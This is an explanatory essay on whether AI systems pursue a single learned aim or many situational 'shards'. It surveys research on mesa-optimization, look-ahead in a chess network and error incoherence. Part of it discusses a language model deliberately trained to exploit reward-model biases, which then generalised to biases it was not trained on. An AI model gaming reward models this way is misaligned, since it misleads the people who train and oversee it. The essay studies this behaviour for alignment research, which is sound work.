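People want to know what an AI system will try to do in situations its developers never tested, which matters more than whether it gets 130 + 245 wrong. If one internal process represents an aim and selects actions that serve it, finding that process might let us predict this. If the system instead has many separate tendencies, each active only in certain situations, there may be no single aim to find. An account of the tendencies seen so far might then not cover new situations, so the argument about prediction would apply to goals as well as sums.

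### Learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how a network could acquire a single aim. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on the system's internal structure rather than its results, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

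Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on a training objective. The network it produces may be an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the training objective. In their example, an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might skillfully navigate to the red objects.

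Someone who had found the objective "reach something red" inside the agent could have predicted this. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its own objective fairly reliably in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective. This assumes that an agent which searches has a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

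They did not expect every network to become an optimizer. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, and developers usually spend far more computing power on training a network than on running it, so training can do most of the work in advance and leave a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". A toy model describes the trade-off. Training chooses x to maximize

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits (each bit halves the number of remaining options). N is the number of situations, x is the amount of optimization the network does when it runs, and f(x) is the amount of optimization training needs to produce a network that can do that much. Training must divide the rest of P among all N situations, but a network that searches can direct all its search at the situation it is in.

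Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, so nearly all of P goes into tuning. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, which gives 125 bits per situation, compared with 100 without search. With 1,000 situations, the best x is the maximum, 100, which gives 100 bits per situation, compared with 10 without search. Search therefore helps more as situations become more varied. But the toy model assumes that every situation needs a completely separate policy. If one heuristic works in many situations, the advantage of search is smaller.

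### Shard theory

In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) offer a different account that begins with human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research center where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to this moment, such as the decision to meet the friend. Over many such events, the person develops a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. The forum LessWrong's reference entry, *shard theory*, extends the idea to artificial networks and defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations".

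Several shards can be active at once. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. A shard that formed when a child drank juice favors plans that lead to more juice, and other shards may favor different plans. The maze agent could have one shard for red things and another for door shapes. In mazes with blue doors and red objects, it might go to a red object in one maze and a blue door in the next, depending on how strong each shard was and what the agent came across first.

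Unlike the heuristics discussed so far, which favor certain answers, a shard favors certain outcomes and can use everything the network represents about the world to reach them. An agent made of shards could therefore plan, and perhaps even search, but it would have no single objective that ranks all its plans in every situation. Someone who knew every shard and its strength in each situation could still predict the agent's behavior, but that account would be long. One reader of the original essay asked for a definition precise enough to give specific predictions, which is a fair criticism of the theory as the essays present it.

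### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network would plausibly need something like internal search to play chess well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for a part of this in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. The researchers studied only Leela's network, without the separate search program it normally uses to explore future moves. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

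"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, the square where the third move ends.

To test this, the researchers patched in activity from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

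They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Zeroing the one attention value that controls this transfer usually had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and depends on them in these positions. It doesn't show that Leela is an optimizer by the definition above, because Leela could follow one line of play without comparing several. Jenner and colleagues didn't test for such comparisons, and they chose positions where look-ahead seemed most likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information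 about positions up to seven moves ahead, which is closer to search. But Cruz found that the look-ahead varies greatly with the position, so even this general-looking process may be active only in some situations.

### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A process that finds good moves also has to control which move is played. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each of Leela's layers into a ranking of moves. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. When they repeated the three tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the results were similar, though somewhat weaker. Leela had apparently found the solution by looking ahead but then output a different move.

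The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's late layers favor safe play. They found a direction in the running state that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the state in the opposite direction in one late layer. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

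The researchers take this as causal evidence that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. However, the effect of the steering was not very specific to overridden solutions. On a general set of puzzles, steering also let Leela solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no solution to override. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so making Leela more aggressive should help for that reason alone.

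Leela also has an output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97 percent of the puzzles in which Leela dropped the solution, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. So the network can rate the better position higher when given each position as input, but it doesn't reliably choose the move that leads to it. Someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it always decides the move would have mispredicted Leela's choice in thousands of positions.

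### Two routes to chocolate

A language model's aim is harder to identify than a chess player's, so researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a known one. During training, a *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and its scores can have biases. The researchers gave the language model invented documents that described 52 of these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

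In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study this model's internal workings and found a feature that represents the biases of reward models in general. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. The model tended to follow a poem with a verse about the poem, although nobody had trained it to do that. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability that it would begin such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent.

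Recommending chocolate was one of the 47 trained behaviors. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that the general bias features supported this answer weakly. Features related to recipes, such as those for herbs, supported it more strongly and didn't depend on the bias features. The model therefore had parallel pathways to the same answer, as in the case of adding numbers.

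Steering the bias features negatively changed the answer to "vegetables", so the general route can affect the outcome even though it is weak. This doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that route, because negative steering can suppress chocolate as well as remove the route's usual support for it.

The two routes predict different behavior in new situations:

| New situation | General route | Recipe route |
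|---|---|---|
| The prompt explains that reward models now dislike chocolate | Stops favoring chocolate | Still favors chocolate |
| The prompt describes a new bias unrelated to food | Exploits the new bias | Has no effect |
| A recipe appears outside a conversation | Has little effect | Still favors chocolate |

In a reported test of the second situation, the model became more likely to exploit newly described biases as its training progressed, which supports the general route. Testing the first situation would be the most informative, because the routes would lead to different answers. The soup example suggests that the model might still choose chocolate, but it is only one prompt.

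It's also unclear whether the general route amounts to a mesa-optimizer. The graphs show bias features combining with features for poetry or law to produce particular additions to an answer, but they don't show the model searching for ways to please a reward model. A shard active in every conversation would fit this evidence equally well. The researchers also knew which aim to look for, which nobody would know with an ordinary model.

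### Systematic and incoherent errors

Another approach is to ask whether a model's failures all go in the same direction, as one might expect if it consistently pursued the wrong aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

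For coding tasks, the researchers checked which tests a model's program passed. Suppose it passes one test in 60 percent of runs. The error is 0.40, bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so the incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. For a single test, the incoherence equals the pass rate, so it is 0.9 for a model that passes in nine runs out of ten and 0 for one that never passes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though their success rates were similar, so success rate can't easily explain the difference.

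The questions themselves might make a model's answers vary more between attempts. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The added variation would then have little to do with the model.

The effect of model size was mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer stepping toward the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

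In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a different aim. RobertM also points out that a model with almost no errors can score as highly incoherent, so a high score doesn't rule out a harmful goal. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In their summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent and say that their method limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

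A more basic problem is that consistent errors don't imply an aim. The invented adder made of heuristics answers 195 to 130 + 245 every time, so its error is entirely bias. A system with a firm aim could also score as highly incoherent if it tried a different method in each run. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. The results are useful evidence about how reliable models are on long tasks, but not about whether a model has a single aim.

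A more informative test is to change the situation and see what the system still pursues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with one agent. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behavior. We would expect this of an agent with a shard for things that look like goals, but not of one with a single well-defined objective. However, an agent with a single objective could make the same mistake if its perception were poor.

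### What arithmetic can tell us about goals

Addition doesn't require search. A network that added perfectly with one algorithm would not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it would have no options to score against an objective. Even conclusive evidence about whether Llama adds with a unified algorithm or a bag of heuristics would therefore not show whether language models represent aims.

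Sums also have a known right answer, so researchers can recognize an error regardless of how they think the model adds, and use it as evidence. But whether an agent's action is an error depends on its aim. The maze agent that walks past a blue door to a red object has failed if its aim was to reach a door, but succeeded if its aim was to reach something red. Chess is an intermediate case because the aim is clear but nobody knows a short procedure for perfect play.

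Because addition has a short, correct algorithm, researchers also know what to look for in a model, such as a variable for the last digit or the carry. Nobody has a comparable description of what it means to be helpful or honest in every situation. Heuristics for addition are surprising because a much simpler solution exists. Goals may have no simpler solution, so a collection of heuristics is more plausible for goals than for addition. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion, because language models face very varied situations. Studying arithmetic can't show which consideration matters more.

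The experimental methods apply to goals better than the findings do. Feucht and colleagues supported their claim that Llama has a shared addition mechanism by moving sums between different kinds of questions. A similar test for goals would keep a suspected aim fixed and change which actions serve it. If the model trained to please reward models learned that those reward models now preferred soup without chocolate, a single controlling aim should make it stop recommending chocolate in any kind of recipe.
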